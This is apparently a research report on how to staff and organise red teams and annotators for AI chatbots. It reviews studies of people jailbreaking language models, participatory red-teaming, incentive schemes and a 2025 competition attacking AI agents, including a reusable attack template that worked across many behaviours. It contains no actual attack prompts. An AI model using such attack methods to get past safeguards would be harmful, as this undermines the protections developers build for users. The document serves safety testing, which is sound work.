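Direct comparisons are scarce. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which medical professionals found clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. This supports adding medical professionals to technical teams but not replacing those teams, which may have found failures that the medical professionals missed.

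In a study by Yu and colleagues, 92 people from different backgrounds tried to get language models past their restrictions. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports that people without computing training or experience with language models could succeed, but those who rated their own knowledge of such attacks higher tended to succeed more often. This result is about how often people succeeded, not the range of failures they found.

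Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who attacked language models in late 2022 and early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release. Most did not belong to formal red teams, which hardly existed then. They included a penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems to test their security), an artist, a game designer, several academics and a person who handled inventory at a weed farm. They did it mainly out of curiosity and for fun. Inie and colleagues identified 12 strategies and 35 more specific techniques from the interviews.

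The interviews are weaker evidence for varied recruitment than they seem, because readers can't tell from them which background led to which technique. Inie and colleagues list job titles separately from everything else to protect participants' identities. The participants had also come across many of each other's ideas, because people were sharing successful attacks on social media within hours of a new model's release. A penetration tester and an artist who read the same posts may have developed similar habits.

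Recruitment may also have narrowed the sample. The researchers began with the most active people in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. They approached twelve people who weren't men, and four agreed to take part. By the end, new interviews added little to the categories, which researchers usually take as a sign that they have interviewed enough people. But as with the Good-Turing estimate, this only shows that interviewing more people of the same kind would add little, and someone who had never joined those discussions might still have added a great deal.

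### Annotators from the targeted group

STAR offers a more controlled comparison, but of personal background rather than professional skill. When a dialogue attacked a demographic group, Weidinger and colleagues normally sent it to annotators from that group, reasoning that members know the stereotypes about themselves better and have a stronger claim to judge what offends them. To test the effect, they also sent some dialogues to people outside the group. The table gives the percentage of dialogues that each set of annotators marked as definitely or probably breaking the rule.

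| Rule | Annotators from the group | Other annotators | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50 | 41 | < 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44 | 41 | 0.37 |
| Both rules together | 45 | 39 | 0.01 |

The paper's text gives 30 per cent instead of 39 for the other annotators. This is probably a mistake, since a second table in the appendix gives 38. But even 39 is odd, because a combined rate should lie between the rates for its two groups, which are both 41 per cent. If the true combined rate is 41, the gap shrinks from six percentage points to about four. The difference is clear only for hate speech.

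Annotators from the group and outsiders also mostly judged different dialogues. Annotators from the group alone judged 59 per cent of the dialogues, outsiders alone judged 24 per cent, and both judged the remaining 17 per cent. Comparing only the dialogues that both judged would be fairer, but the sample would be much smaller.

For broadening a search, the kinds of problems each side noticed are more useful than the totals. Members of the group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, which assign a supposedly flattering trait to a whole group. Outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. They were also more likely to pass a reply because it contained a refusal or disclaimer. Weidinger and colleagues noticed these patterns while reading a sample of the annotators' explanations and did not count them. If the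 patterns hold, a team made up entirely of group members would also miss some problems.

A higher rate doesn't prove that the group's members were right, since there is no independent answer to check against. Weidinger and colleagues argue instead that the targets of hate speech have the best claim to decide what counts as hateful. A developer can accept this and still send a sample to outsiders to see which failure types they flag.

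For red-teamers, the benefit of matching attackers to the group they target is less clear. Weidinger and colleagues assigned half of the attacks on each group to members of that group and half to other people. Matched attackers got the model to break the assigned rule in 26 per cent of dialogues, compared with 29 per cent for the others (p = 0.30). They got it to break any rule in 41 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the others (p = 0.10).

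Neither difference is significant. The second result could mean that people who know a stereotype well come across more failures outside their assignment, or it could be chance. Nobody counted how many different stereotypes each group provoked.

### People who attack a stereotype about themselves

Kim and colleagues looked more closely at what such red-teamers do, recruiting 20 current and former students of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans consider graduates of these universities less able, and this prejudice can affect hiring, friendships and marriage. Outsiders may not recognise it as prejudice because it looks like a fair judgement of merit.

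Each participant had 45 minutes to make a chatbot of their choice produce harmful statements about such graduates. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 too ambiguous to classify. Many drew on their own lives. One had worked as a private tutor and built a scenario from what colleagues had told him about parents who wanted tutors only from prestigious universities.

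The insults were easy to recognise, but participants also objected when the chatbot described discrimination as a fact of life and advised people to overcome it through their own efforts. Kim and colleagues sorted the harmful behaviour into seven kinds. The most common was implicitly assuming that regional universities or their students were inferior (35 instances), followed by presenting unequal treatment as a fact (27). In 17 cases, the chatbot added a prejudice that the participant hadn't mentioned.

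An annotator looking for slurs might approve many of these replies. Participants believed that outsiders couldn't have asked such probing questions, but this is untested because no outsiders took part. All seven kinds also concern one stereotype, so the study shows depth in a single area more than breadth.

Personal experience didn't stop participants from repeating themselves. They tended to keep a request that had worked and change the role or the setting. One used role-play in five of her eight attacks, casting the chatbot as a different character each time. The group as a whole used a range of tactics. Kim and colleagues assigned 104 tactic labels to the 82 attempts, since one attempt could combine several, and the labels were about as varied as if participants had used 4.3 of the six tactics equally often.

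But much of that range may have come from the organisers. Participants had a card with suggested tactics, and most kept it open as they worked. Five of the six tactics in the final list came from the card, and those five account for 95 of the 104 labels. The participants mainly contributed the content of the attacks.

The work also upset participants, who completed psychological questionnaires before and after the task. Distress rose sharply (d = 1.08, where d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes), and so did negative emotions (d = 1.00). Participants became more conscious of stigma (d = 0.71) and thought less well of their own group (d = 0.47), though this last change was barely significant. Their individual self-esteem didn't change significantly.

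Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Some felt the chatbot had learned what everyone secretly thought of them. One said a failed attack was a relief, because she agreed with the chatbot's kinder answer. Such reactions could also affect the search, because they give a red-teamer a reason to stop probing just before a failure.

The researchers had screened this group for signs of trauma, and these effects still appeared, so a less careful organiser might cause more harm. The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the distress came from attacking a stereotype about oneself rather than from reading hateful text in general. It also had no follow-up, so it can't show how long the distress lasted. Most participants valued the experience and said they would do it again, and 14 wanted more time.

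Kim and colleagues recommend telling people about the risks before they agree to take part, and counting a good reply from the chatbot as a useful result too. Participants in their study could stop at any time and still receive full payment. Ahmad and colleagues warn that red-teaming can harm participants, especially those from marginalised groups, and call for fair pay, informed consent and mental health support.

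Given STAR's results, an organiser has little reason to require people to prompt a model to abuse their own group. Members of the group who want to should be able to, and others could help choose the scenarios without having to provoke the replies. The measured effect of matching people to the targeted group is in annotation, though annotators also have to read the abuse.

### A worked example with 20 failure types

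Suppose a system has 20 failure types and a specialist knows ten of them well. In one day, the specialist has a 0.5 chance of finding each familiar type and a 0.02 chance of finding each of the others. The developer can pay for two days of searching.

If the same specialist works both days, the chance of missing a familiar type twice is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the expected number of familiar types found is 10 × 0.75 = 7.5. The expected number of unfamiliar types found is 10 × (1 − 0.98 × 0.98), or about 0.4. The developer could instead give the second day to a specialist with the opposite strengths, or to a generalist who finds every type with chance 0.1.

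| Who works the two days | Types familiar to the first specialist | Other types | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same specialist twice | 7.5 | 0.4 | 7.9 |
| The specialist and a generalist | 5.5 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| Two specialists with opposite strengths | 5.1 | 5.1 | 10.2 |

The second specialist is clearly the best choice, but the developer has to know which strengths are missing. The two specialists' strengths can partly overlap. If the second knows five of the first one's failure types and five of the others, the expected total is still about 9.0.

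The generalist lowers the total from 7.9 to 6.7 but triples the number of unfamiliar types found, from 0.4 to 1.2. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious the unfamiliar types are. A developer who already has tests for wrong doses might gladly give up two more types of dosing error for one failure that nobody had considered. But variety achieves little without skill, since two generalists would find only 3.8 types between them.

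The generalist also becomes more useful relative to the specialist as the search goes on. After two days, another day from the specialist adds 1.4 new types on average, and a day from the generalist adds 1.2. After three days, most of the familiar types have already been found, so another day from the specialist adds only 0.8, compared with 1.1 from the generalist. With these numbers, the fourth day should go to the generalist.

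All of this assumes that finds are independent, so that missing a type on Monday doesn't affect the chance of finding it on Tuesday. Fixation breaks this assumption. A specialist who repeats Monday's attempts on Tuesday will find less than the calculation predicts. In the worst case, the second day adds nothing and the specialist's total stays at the 5.2 types expected from one day, so the generalist, with 6.7, finds more even in total. With these chances, the generalist's total is higher once repetition removes about 45 per cent of the new finds expected from the specialist's second day.

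Two people may also not search independently if, for instance, they trained together or read the same guide. Their second day of searching would then add less as well, even if their job titles are very different.

### Adding new bug hunters

Software companies face a similar choice when they run bug bounty programmes, which pay outside bug hunters for the security flaws they report. Maillart and colleagues (2017), in *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?*, analysed public data from such programmes. They found that the chance of discovering another bug in the same programme falls quickly, and that rewards can hardly rise fast enough to make up for it. Hunters therefore have good reason to switch to new programmes, where easy bugs remain, and companies gain from attracting many hunters with varied expertise.

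The falling chance of a new find resembles the specialist's later days in the example, but fixation needn't be the cause. Once someone has reported the easy bugs, even an open-minded hunter has fewer left to find. A better test would send newcomers and experienced hunters to the same programme at the same time and compare the kinds of bug they report. People can also usually agree on whether a security bug is real, which isn't true of many chatbot failures.

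For the medical chatbot, these results suggest a mixed team of six, such as a pharmacist, a paediatric nurse, an experienced red-teamer, a parent, someone who cares for an elderly relative, and a person with no connection to medicine or AI. The pharmacist and nurse could also judge the answers that need clinical knowledge.

After the first round of free tasks, the developer can check whether people with different backgrounds found different failures by counting the failure types that only one person found, for each member of the team. If the pharmacist found every type the nurse did, the next place on the team should go to someone with a different background. The count is fair only if everyone had the same number of tasks, and two free tasks each are too few to judge anyone. It also doesn't measure how serious the failures are, so a person who found only one unique type may still have been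 the most valuable member of the team.

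## Rotating work, sharing finds and paying for new ones

A team with varied backgrounds can still fall into habits. For example, a pharmacist might get good at finding dosage errors and keep looking for them, a colleague might copy her approach, and a bonus for each reported failure would reward them both. An organiser can interrupt these habits by changing what people work on, when they see each other's finds, and what they are paid for.

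Rotating work can mean giving people a break from a problem, having them alternate between two problems, or giving an old problem to a new person. The experiments on these approaches used puzzles and idea-generation tasks, so applying their results to red-teaming is an inference.

### A break from the problem

People sometimes do better on a problem after setting it aside, an effect psychologists call incubation. In 1991 Smith and Blankenship studied it with the kind of word puzzle that Wiley later used in her baseball experiment. They put misleading words next to the clues in some puzzles, then let people retry the puzzles they had failed, either immediately or after a break. The break helped people who had seen the misleading words. One explanation is that the wrong answers fade from memory and stop interfering. *Jumping About*, a paper on mind-wandering and creativity, describes another,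 in which leaving a task changes how people direct their attention.

In 2009, Sio and Ormerod pooled 117 studies of incubation, or taking a break from a problem, and found an average benefit of about 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a person who took a break would outscore one who didn't about 58 per cent of the time, with 50 per cent meaning no benefit. The gain was larger for tasks with many possible answers, which red-teaming resembles, and when people had worked on the problem for longer before the break. It was smaller when people filled the break with demanding work, so an hour of labelling difficult transcripts is probably a poor way to rest from writing attacks.

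If breaks help by making people forget, a red-teamer who returns from one should try something new before rereading the log, because the log would remind them of their old attempts. But a pharmacist will probably still think of doses after a break, just as Wiley's baseball fans needed hints as well as a break.

### Switching between two problems

Lu, Akinola and Mason ran two experiments on switching between tasks in 2017. In one, people had to come up with many ideas, and in the other they had to find correct answers. Some participants alternated continually between two tasks, some switched whenever they liked, and some switched once, at the halfway point. Those who alternated continually did best in both experiments. In further studies, when people could choose an approach, the great majority did not choose continual alternation.

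Columbia Business School's *Stop Stressing So Much About Multitasking* explains that people who feel they are in a groove are often "generating different versions of the same basic idea". A red-teamer who keeps refilling a template is doing the same thing. This suggests that an organiser should decide when people switch tasks, since those who most need to switch may feel that they are doing well.

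FORRT's replication database, on its page *"Switching On" creativity*, records one attempt to repeat this work, a successful one by Parsons and colleagues in 2025. But Sio, Lortie-Forgues and Marsh (2024), in *Effects of task characteristics and task-switching on remote associates test problem solving*, did not find the expected benefit. In their first study, 100 people recruited online each tried to solve 24 word puzzles. They saw half of the puzzles for up to 30 seconds without interruption, and the other half in three rounds of up to ten seconds, with other puzzles in between. They solved slightly fewer of the interrupted puzzles (35 per cent) than of the uninterrupted ones (40 per cent, p = 0.01).

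The short turns may explain this. People took about eleven seconds on average to solve a puzzle, so a ten-second limit must often have cut them off just before they found the answer. A red-teamer who has spent ten messages building a conversation with a chatbot could lose just as much from a badly timed switch.

Taking their two studies together, Sio and colleagues nonetheless suggest that switching may broaden the search, which they judged by how closely each guess resembled the one before it. This result matters more to a red team than the number of puzzles solved, because a chatbot can fail in many ways while a word puzzle has one right answer. The researchers also cite earlier work in which switching helped most when a puzzle contained misleading information, or when people were listing ideas for a loosely defined topic. Listing ways a medical chatbot could harm someone is a task of the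 second kind.

### A new person on an old problem

In 2005 Choi and Thompson compared groups that kept the same members with groups that replaced one member between two creative tasks. Groups with a newcomer produced more ideas and more kinds of ideas. A second experiment confirmed this and found that newcomers also made the existing members more creative.

Laboratory groups lose little when a member leaves, because nobody has had time to become skilled. But a red-teamer who has spent a week on one part of a chatbot knows which questions it refuses, which wording it misinterprets, and which odd replies are harmless, and a newcomer has to learn all of this.

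Switching between familiar areas takes up much less of a tester's time than constant reassignment to new ones, if testers can quickly pick up where they left off. Suppose each tester has 48 hours for searching and needs three hours to learn a new area before finding anything useful. A tester who stays in one area spends three hours learning it, or about 6 per cent of the time. One who moves to an unfamiliar area after every six-hour day spends 24 hours learning, which is half the time. A tester who alternates between the same two areas spends only six hours learning them, however often they switch.

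A newcomer would learn faster with handover notes, but would also see what the last person thought was worth trying. A compromise is to let the newcomer explore for an hour and write down some ideas before reading the notes.

### Working apart and pooling later

Experienced team members, like newcomers, pick up ideas from colleagues. Teams often share finds in a chat channel as they work, to avoid duplication and keep everyone motivated. Research on brainstorming suggests this can narrow the range of failures people look for.

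Diehl and Stroebe (1987) compared groups that talked together with the same number of people working alone. The people working alone produced more ideas in total, even after the researchers combined their lists and removed duplicates, mainly because only one person in a group can speak at a time. People in separate rooms who had to wait until nobody else was speaking produced roughly half as many ideas as people who could speak at any time.

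This explanation, that people have to wait for a turn to speak, fits red-teaming badly because six people can type to six copies of a chatbot at once. Kohn and Smith (2011) found that people who exchanged ideas while brainstorming covered fewer categories than the same number working separately, and that people's ideas came to resemble those they had seen. They called this collaborative fixation. Waiting can't explain why people take up each other's ideas, so a shared channel could have the same effect on a red team even if everyone can type freely.

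Colleagues' finds can still be useful later, for the same reason that examples may do less harm after a first attempt. Team members can search separately, then pool their finds and use the list to decide where to look next. Pairing a specialist with a newcomer, as Wiley and Jolly's experiment suggests, fits best after this solo search, when the specialist has run out of ideas.

Separate work also helps to estimate what both searchers missed. Suppose the pharmacist finds 12 failure types and the nurse finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The nurse found 8 of the pharmacist's 12, or two thirds. If she found the same proportion of all the failure types, then her 10 are two thirds of the total, and the total is 15:

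estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

Together they found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 of an estimated 15 types, so about one remains. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

The calculation assumes that the two searches were independent. If the nurse had read the pharmacist's finds and confirmed ten of them, the estimate would be 12 × 10 ÷ 10 = 12, and it would look as if nothing was left to find. Similar training or a few failures that anyone would notice can also inflate the overlap, so the result is best treated as a minimum.

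### Moving people to new targets in rounds

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier project that steered people to new targets in stages. About twenty trained annotators acted as red-teamers by writing short texts to fool a program that detects hate speech, and they also labelled the texts. They produced about 40,000 texts in four rounds, and the researchers retrained the program after each round.

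| Round | How the annotators chose what to write |
|---|---|
| 1 | They followed their own ideas and whatever had fooled the program so far. |
| 2 | They worked from a list of hard cases, and made small changes to texts that often reversed the correct label. |
| 3 | They looked for real hateful posts online and adapted them. |
| 4 | They did the same, but each concentrated on an assigned group, such as Muslims or women. |

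Programs trained on the later rounds performed better on test data and were harder to fool. Changing the targets may have helped by leading annotators to write material they wouldn't have written in the first round. But the program, the amount of training data and the annotators' experience all changed too, and no comparison team worked for four rounds without new targets. The project is therefore weak evidence that changing the targets widened the search, though it is a good model of how to organise such work.

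Retraining probably discouraged repetition too, because a trick was less likely to work again once the program had learned from it. Luchins's extinction problem put similar pressure on his solvers. A developer could have the same effect on red-teamers by repairing the chatbot between rounds, as long as the repair covers the whole failure type and not just the reported wording.

### Paying for surprising errors

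Pay can also make repetition less attractive. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2015) paid people recruited online to find web pages that an automatic classifier would get wrong. Advertisers used such classifiers to keep their adverts away from content such as hate speech.

The reward was proportional to the size of the classifier's error. Suppose the classifier gives a page a 95 per cent chance of being harmless, and people who check it find that it contains hate speech. The error is 0.95, so with a maximum reward of one dollar the finder gets 95 cents. If the classifier had given the page a 55 per cent chance, the finder would get 55 cents. Paying more for confident errors makes sense because the developer has no warning of them, but already knows that the classifier is unreliable on borderline pages.

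People found more errors this way than standard methods did, and many more high-confidence errors. The errors also seemed to form coherent areas that the classifier had missed completely, which is close to what this report calls failure types.

Attenberg and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier versions of the system didn't quite work, and workers can still game the final rule. If a worker can find three borderline errors in the time it takes to find one confident error, the borderline errors pay $1.65 in total and the confident one pays 95 cents. A worker who discovers an area of confident errors can also keep submitting pages from it, because the tenth page earns as much as the first.

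An organiser could discourage such repetition by lowering the reward each time a failure type comes up again. For instance, the first find of a type could earn the full amount, the second half, the third a third, and so on. With the medical chatbot's 430 wrong doses and ten failures of each of seven other types, equal pay for every find would send 86 per cent of the money to wrong doses. Under the declining reward, wrong doses would earn 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/430, or about 6.6 full rewards, and each of the other types would earn about 2.9, so wrong doses would receive about 24 per cent of the money.

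If red-teamers were paid for new failure types, they would argue that a wrong dose of ibuprofen and a wrong dose of paracetamol are different types, so someone with no financial stake in the answer has to decide. The rule also gives people a reason to hide a promising area from their colleagues. It underpays anyone who collects the cases a developer needs to test a fix, and that work is better paid by the hour.

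### What a large competition rewarded

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a much larger exercise with cash prizes, run by Gray Swan and sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents, which are systems that can take actions such as buying things or opening records. They made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 succeeded.

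The prizes totalled $171,800 and rewarded the total number of successful attacks, quantity and speed, and the first success against a target. The organisers say that several leaderboards encouraged varied strategies, but none of the prizes they describe rewarded an attack for being different. A prize for the first success draws people to unbeaten targets, but someone can win it by using an old tactic on a new target.

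| Scheme | What earns money | What a repeat earns |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | A fixed number of conversations | As much as the first attack |
| *Beat the Machine* | The size of the classifier's error | As much as the first error |
| The 2025 competition | Being first, fast or successful most often | Credit towards the total, but no second prize for being first |
| Declining reward (an illustration) | Finding a failure, with less for each repeat of its type | Less each time |

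The organisers also added variety by introducing new target behaviours and new agent abilities every week for four weeks. This guaranteed that people attacked many kinds of target, and it resembles Vidgen's rounds more than a novelty prize.

It didn't guarantee many tactics. To look for reuse, the researchers compared successful single-message attacks on different behaviours and linked those with nearly identical embeddings. They found clusters in which one template had worked, with minimal changes, on at least five behaviours and two models. One such attack succeeded on 58 per cent of all the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33 per cent on Llama 3.3 70B. Most attacks were still specific to one behaviour and one model.

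A prize for the most successes clearly favours a template like this, though the competition is not evidence that the prize caused people to use it. The template is also an important find, because one attack that works on so many behaviours points to a common weakness. But the developer learns of the weakness from the first few successes, and a script could test the remaining behaviours more cheaply than a person.

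The organisers of another public event, the DEFCON contest, changed the task. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the 2024 contest was more procedural than the 2023 one and aimed to simulate a realistic evaluation of a language model instead of collecting one-off prompts. A contest like this can reward someone for showing how a failure arises and how often, which makes 50 copies of the same attack less valuable.

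### How employers set the targets

Most professional red-teamers work for employers, who often decide what counts as a find. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. One worked on a system that writes comments under social media posts. His team of four divided up a list of keywords and kept their discussions to it. Another wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of four or five thousand sensitive terms.

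One interviewee's team reassigned areas each day, so that one person attacked A while another attacked B. Daily rotation spreads effort across the known areas, but a team could still find nothing outside them, so someone also has to be free to look for new areas.

Ren and colleagues also found that working closely with developers can narrow the search. One interviewee said that red-teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for the faults that training suggests, which makes them less creative and leads them to attack where developers have already built defences. This is one person's impression, but it fits Choi and Thompson's result and is a reason to bring in outsiders.

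Some employers didn't want certain finds. A red-teamer who tested weather software said his team got into the underlying system and exposed a flaw the defenders couldn't repair. Leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop. Another red-teamer said that on the fifth day of testing, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win. Eleven interviewees said red-teaming began only after the software was built, when a serious new failure is most expensive to fix. A bonus for new failure types won't achieve much if the same manager punishes people for finding failures the manager doesn't want found.

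The interviews show how such pressures work, but not how common they are. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience, some were recruited through other participants' networks, and nobody measured how varied their finds were. A poster that AI Village lists for the DEF CON 34 conference also reports interviews with 17 practitioners, who described the organisation and its assumptions about likely attackers as the main influences on an exercise.

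Old datasets can also determine what red-teamers test for. Of the 22 practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, ten reused existing collections of attacks and often adopted their definitions of harm. Some had good reasons, such as wanting a fair comparison with earlier work. But one said that a well-known collection with more than 100 labelled harmful actions mostly repeated the same actions in different words. Another found that many prompts in a second collection differed only superficially.

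Teams share finds by reusing old attacks, which may lead to collaborative fixation across a whole field. The interviews can't confirm this, since a team that reuses 500 old attacks may also write many new ones. A team can reduce the risk by running the old attacks automatically to check for known failures and having people search for new ones.

The practitioners also differed in how they sorted new material. One defined 22 categories before searching, while another read users' conversations and then grouped them into six types. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues point out that fixed categories can miss unexpected harms, and that categories made afterwards depend more on the researcher's judgement. A red team can use a fixed list with an extra category for finds that don't fit, as long as somebody reads those finds before the next round.

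### A two-week schedule for six people

The following schedule is an untested proposal for the medical chatbot's team, and the lengths of the periods are guesses. It covers six areas, in this order: wrong doses, missed emergencies, invented references, manipulation, privacy, and forgotten information. Each person works on two neighbouring areas at a time, and two people work separately on each area.

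| Days | Activity | What people can see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Solo search in two areas | Their own log |
| 3, morning | Pooling and reassignment | The list of failure types, without the wording of the attacks |
| 3, afternoon, to 5 | Solo search in one old area and one new one | Their own log and the list; the new area's log after an hour |
| 6, morning | Pooling and reassignment | The updated list |
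| 6, afternoon, to 9 | Solo search in one old area and one new one | As on days 3 to 5 |
| 10 | Final pooling and rechecking | Everything |

During the solo periods, people switch between their two areas about once an hour, but may finish a conversation first. They also spend the last half hour of each day looking for failures outside all six areas. At each reassignment, everyone keeps the newer of their two areas and replaces the older one with the next in the order, which returns to doses after forgotten information. The pharmacist, for example, starts on doses and emergencies, moves to emergencies and invented references, and finishes on invented references and manipulation.

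Every area therefore always has one person who knows it and, after each reassignment, one newcomer. By the end, four people have searched each area, and each person has worked in four areas. If each person searches alone for eight days at six hours a day and needs three hours to learn each area, they spend 12 of their 48 hours, or a quarter of the time, learning. A team with a very complicated product should therefore probably reassign people only once.

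On day 3, the coordinator can compare the two people's finds in each area to estimate how much they both missed. Later comparisons are less reliable because everyone has seen the list by then.

Everyone earns an hourly wage, plus a fixed bonus for each failure type that wasn't on the list at the last pooling session. If two people separately find the same new type, both get the full bonus, so neither has a reason to rush or to hide a find at the session. The coordinator, who earns no bonus, decides which types are new.

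The coordinator can also use the log to check whether the reassignments are worthwhile. From the afternoon of day 3, they can count how many new failure types in each area come from the newcomer and how many from the person who stayed. If those who stayed keep finding most of the new types, the team should rotate less often.

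## Keeping annotators open to unfamiliar failures

A new failure type helps the developer only if someone recognises it. Unlike a red-teamer, who has to think of something to try, an annotator already has the failure in front of them. Suppose the medical chatbot recommends amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, to a patient who earlier mentioned a penicillin allergy. The annotator has to notice the contradiction, recognise it as a failure and give it a label that the developer can use.

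An annotator who has spent a week checking doses could mishandle a response that recommends amoxicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. They may confirm that the dose is correct and move on. They may remember the allergy but assume that a pharmacist would catch it. Or they may choose "wrong dose" because no available label is closer. The best evidence on such mistakes comes from studies of people labelling text for other purposes or searching images for tumours, weapons or letters.

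### Labels suggested in advance

Many annotation projects have software label the material first and then ask people to correct it. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) tested how this affects trained annotators. Five MIT students, with two months of training and five months of annotating behind them, worked on the grammar of 360 sentences written by learners of English. For every sentence, one student labelled each word from scratch and a second corrected those labels. Two more corrected the output of two programs, Turbo and RBG. Nobody told the correctors where the labels came from.

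This produced three answer keys. For each key, the table gives the percentage of words that each program linked to the right word with the right grammatical relation.

| Program | Key based on a person's labels | Key based on its own output | Key based on the other program's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo | 82.3 | 89.2 | 84.4 |
| RBG | 82.1 | 87.9 | 84.9 |

Each program scored about six or seven points higher when the key was its own corrected output. The correctors might have been right to leave those labels alone, so the fifth student ranked the competing labels without knowing their source. The key based on a person's labels ranked higher in 57 to 64 per cent of disagreements, depending on the program and the kind of label. Anchoring had therefore changed the labels and made them somewhat worse. The students who corrected a colleague's work may have anchored too, but on better labels.

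Annotators often have to use their own judgement about a chatbot's reply, whereas grammar has detailed rules. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied a task that leaves more room for interpretation than grammar does. In their main experiment, crowdworkers marked which of 20 themes appeared in each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

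When annotators couldn't see the labels proposed by the language model GPT-4, the majority chose 40 per cent of them. When they could, the figure rose to between 81 and 87 per cent, even if the suggestions were marked as coming from AI. The suggestions didn't make annotators faster, but made them more confident. The number of excerpts labelled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

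GPT-4 also looked much more accurate when the researchers graded it against labels it had influenced. Its average F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly added labels and is 1 for a perfect match, rose from 0.47 to 0.79. A developer who uses a model to suggest failure labels and then tests the same model on the corrected labels could overestimate its accuracy in the same way.

The themes had no independently correct answers, so some suggestions may have reminded people of something they had overlooked. Specialists might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers. But the participants chose from a fixed list, so the experiment can't show what happens to a theme missing from that list. A model that doesn't recognise the allergy failure would probably suggest "no fault", which gives the annotator a reason to pass the reply.

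### Missing the second failure

A single reply may both give a wrong dose and discourage the patient from seeing a doctor. Radiologists call the tendency to miss a second abnormality after finding a first "satisfaction of search". Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, report that this tendency can account for up to a third of certain errors in reading scans.

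The term "satisfaction of search" reflects a 1960s theory that radiologists feel satisfied after finding one abnormality and stop looking. The evidence for this is mixed. In one early test, radiologists spent as much time on images with several abnormalities as on images with one. In another, they spent less time on images with several, but they ran out of time on more than 80 per cent of trials. An eye-tracking experiment found that people rarely stopped right after their first find. In later work, though, people who searched for less time after the first find missed more. *Satisfaction of search*, an experiment modelled on reading medical images, also links missed second targets to stopping early.

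Another theory holds that finding one target prepares people to look for similar ones. This is more worrying because it would make annotators more likely to miss unfamiliar failures. Adamo and colleagues describe a simulated baggage search with nearly 100 possible targets, in which people were more likely to miss a second target if it differed from the first. They still missed some identical targets, so similarity can't be the whole explanation.

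An annotator reads a short reply from beginning to end, so it is harder to stop early than with a medical scan. A long conversation is more like a scan because the annotator can jump around in it. An annotation form that accepts only one label per reply can also cause the problem by itself. *Why we still miss breast cancers* advises radiologists to survey the whole image before concentrating on the main finding. Annotators could similarly read the whole conversation before choosing any label, then choose all that apply.

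### Rare failures

People also miss targets more often when the targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in images cluttered with other objects. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later demonstrations of this effect with driving hazards, baggage scans, mammograms and skin lesions.

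Detection depends on how rare each target is, as well as on the overall rate of targets. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game with 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Players spotted 27 per cent of those, compared with 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time. Part of the gap could have arisen because some items were easier to see. Similarly, an annotator who sees wrong doses every hour may be alert to them but miss a failure that turns up twice a month. Unlike annotators facing unfamiliar failures, the players knew to look for all 78 items.

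The same effect is less certain in annotators, because it depends on whether people learn if their answers were right. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people classified items one at a time. As a category grew rarer, people who got feedback became more reluctant to use it, while people who got none started to include doubtful cases. In a test with driving hazards, rarity made people miss more hazards only when they got feedback.

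An annotator who judges one reply at a time and never hears whether they were right might become too strict. But being stricter wouldn't necessarily help them notice unfamiliar failures. An annotator who stops finding clear dosing errors may start marking slightly vague doses as wrong and still not notice when a reply overlooks a patient's allergy.

### Looking for something else

People can miss even an obvious oddity when they are looking for something else. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In 2013 Drew, Võ and Wolfe put a picture of a gorilla in a lung scan that radiologists were checking for nodules. Nearly 83 per cent of the radiologists did not report it, according to Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*.

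Besides studies in which the unexpected object had no medical importance, such as a gorilla, *Inattentional blindness in medicine* covers studies in which it did, such as a large breast mass. Wolfe et al. (2017) point out that radiologists know that looking for such incidental findings is part of their task. Annotators may not know that their task includes looking for unfamiliar failures unless this is in their instructions.

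Kates and colleagues studied written text, so their experiment is the closest of these to reading a chatbot's replies. They gave 90 non-radiologist doctors twelve minutes to read four radiology reports and describe any abnormalities. One report had an extra sentence in the middle of a passage about the patient's bones. Some doctors saw a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and others saw a normal finding about the patient's pupils, which didn't belong in that report.

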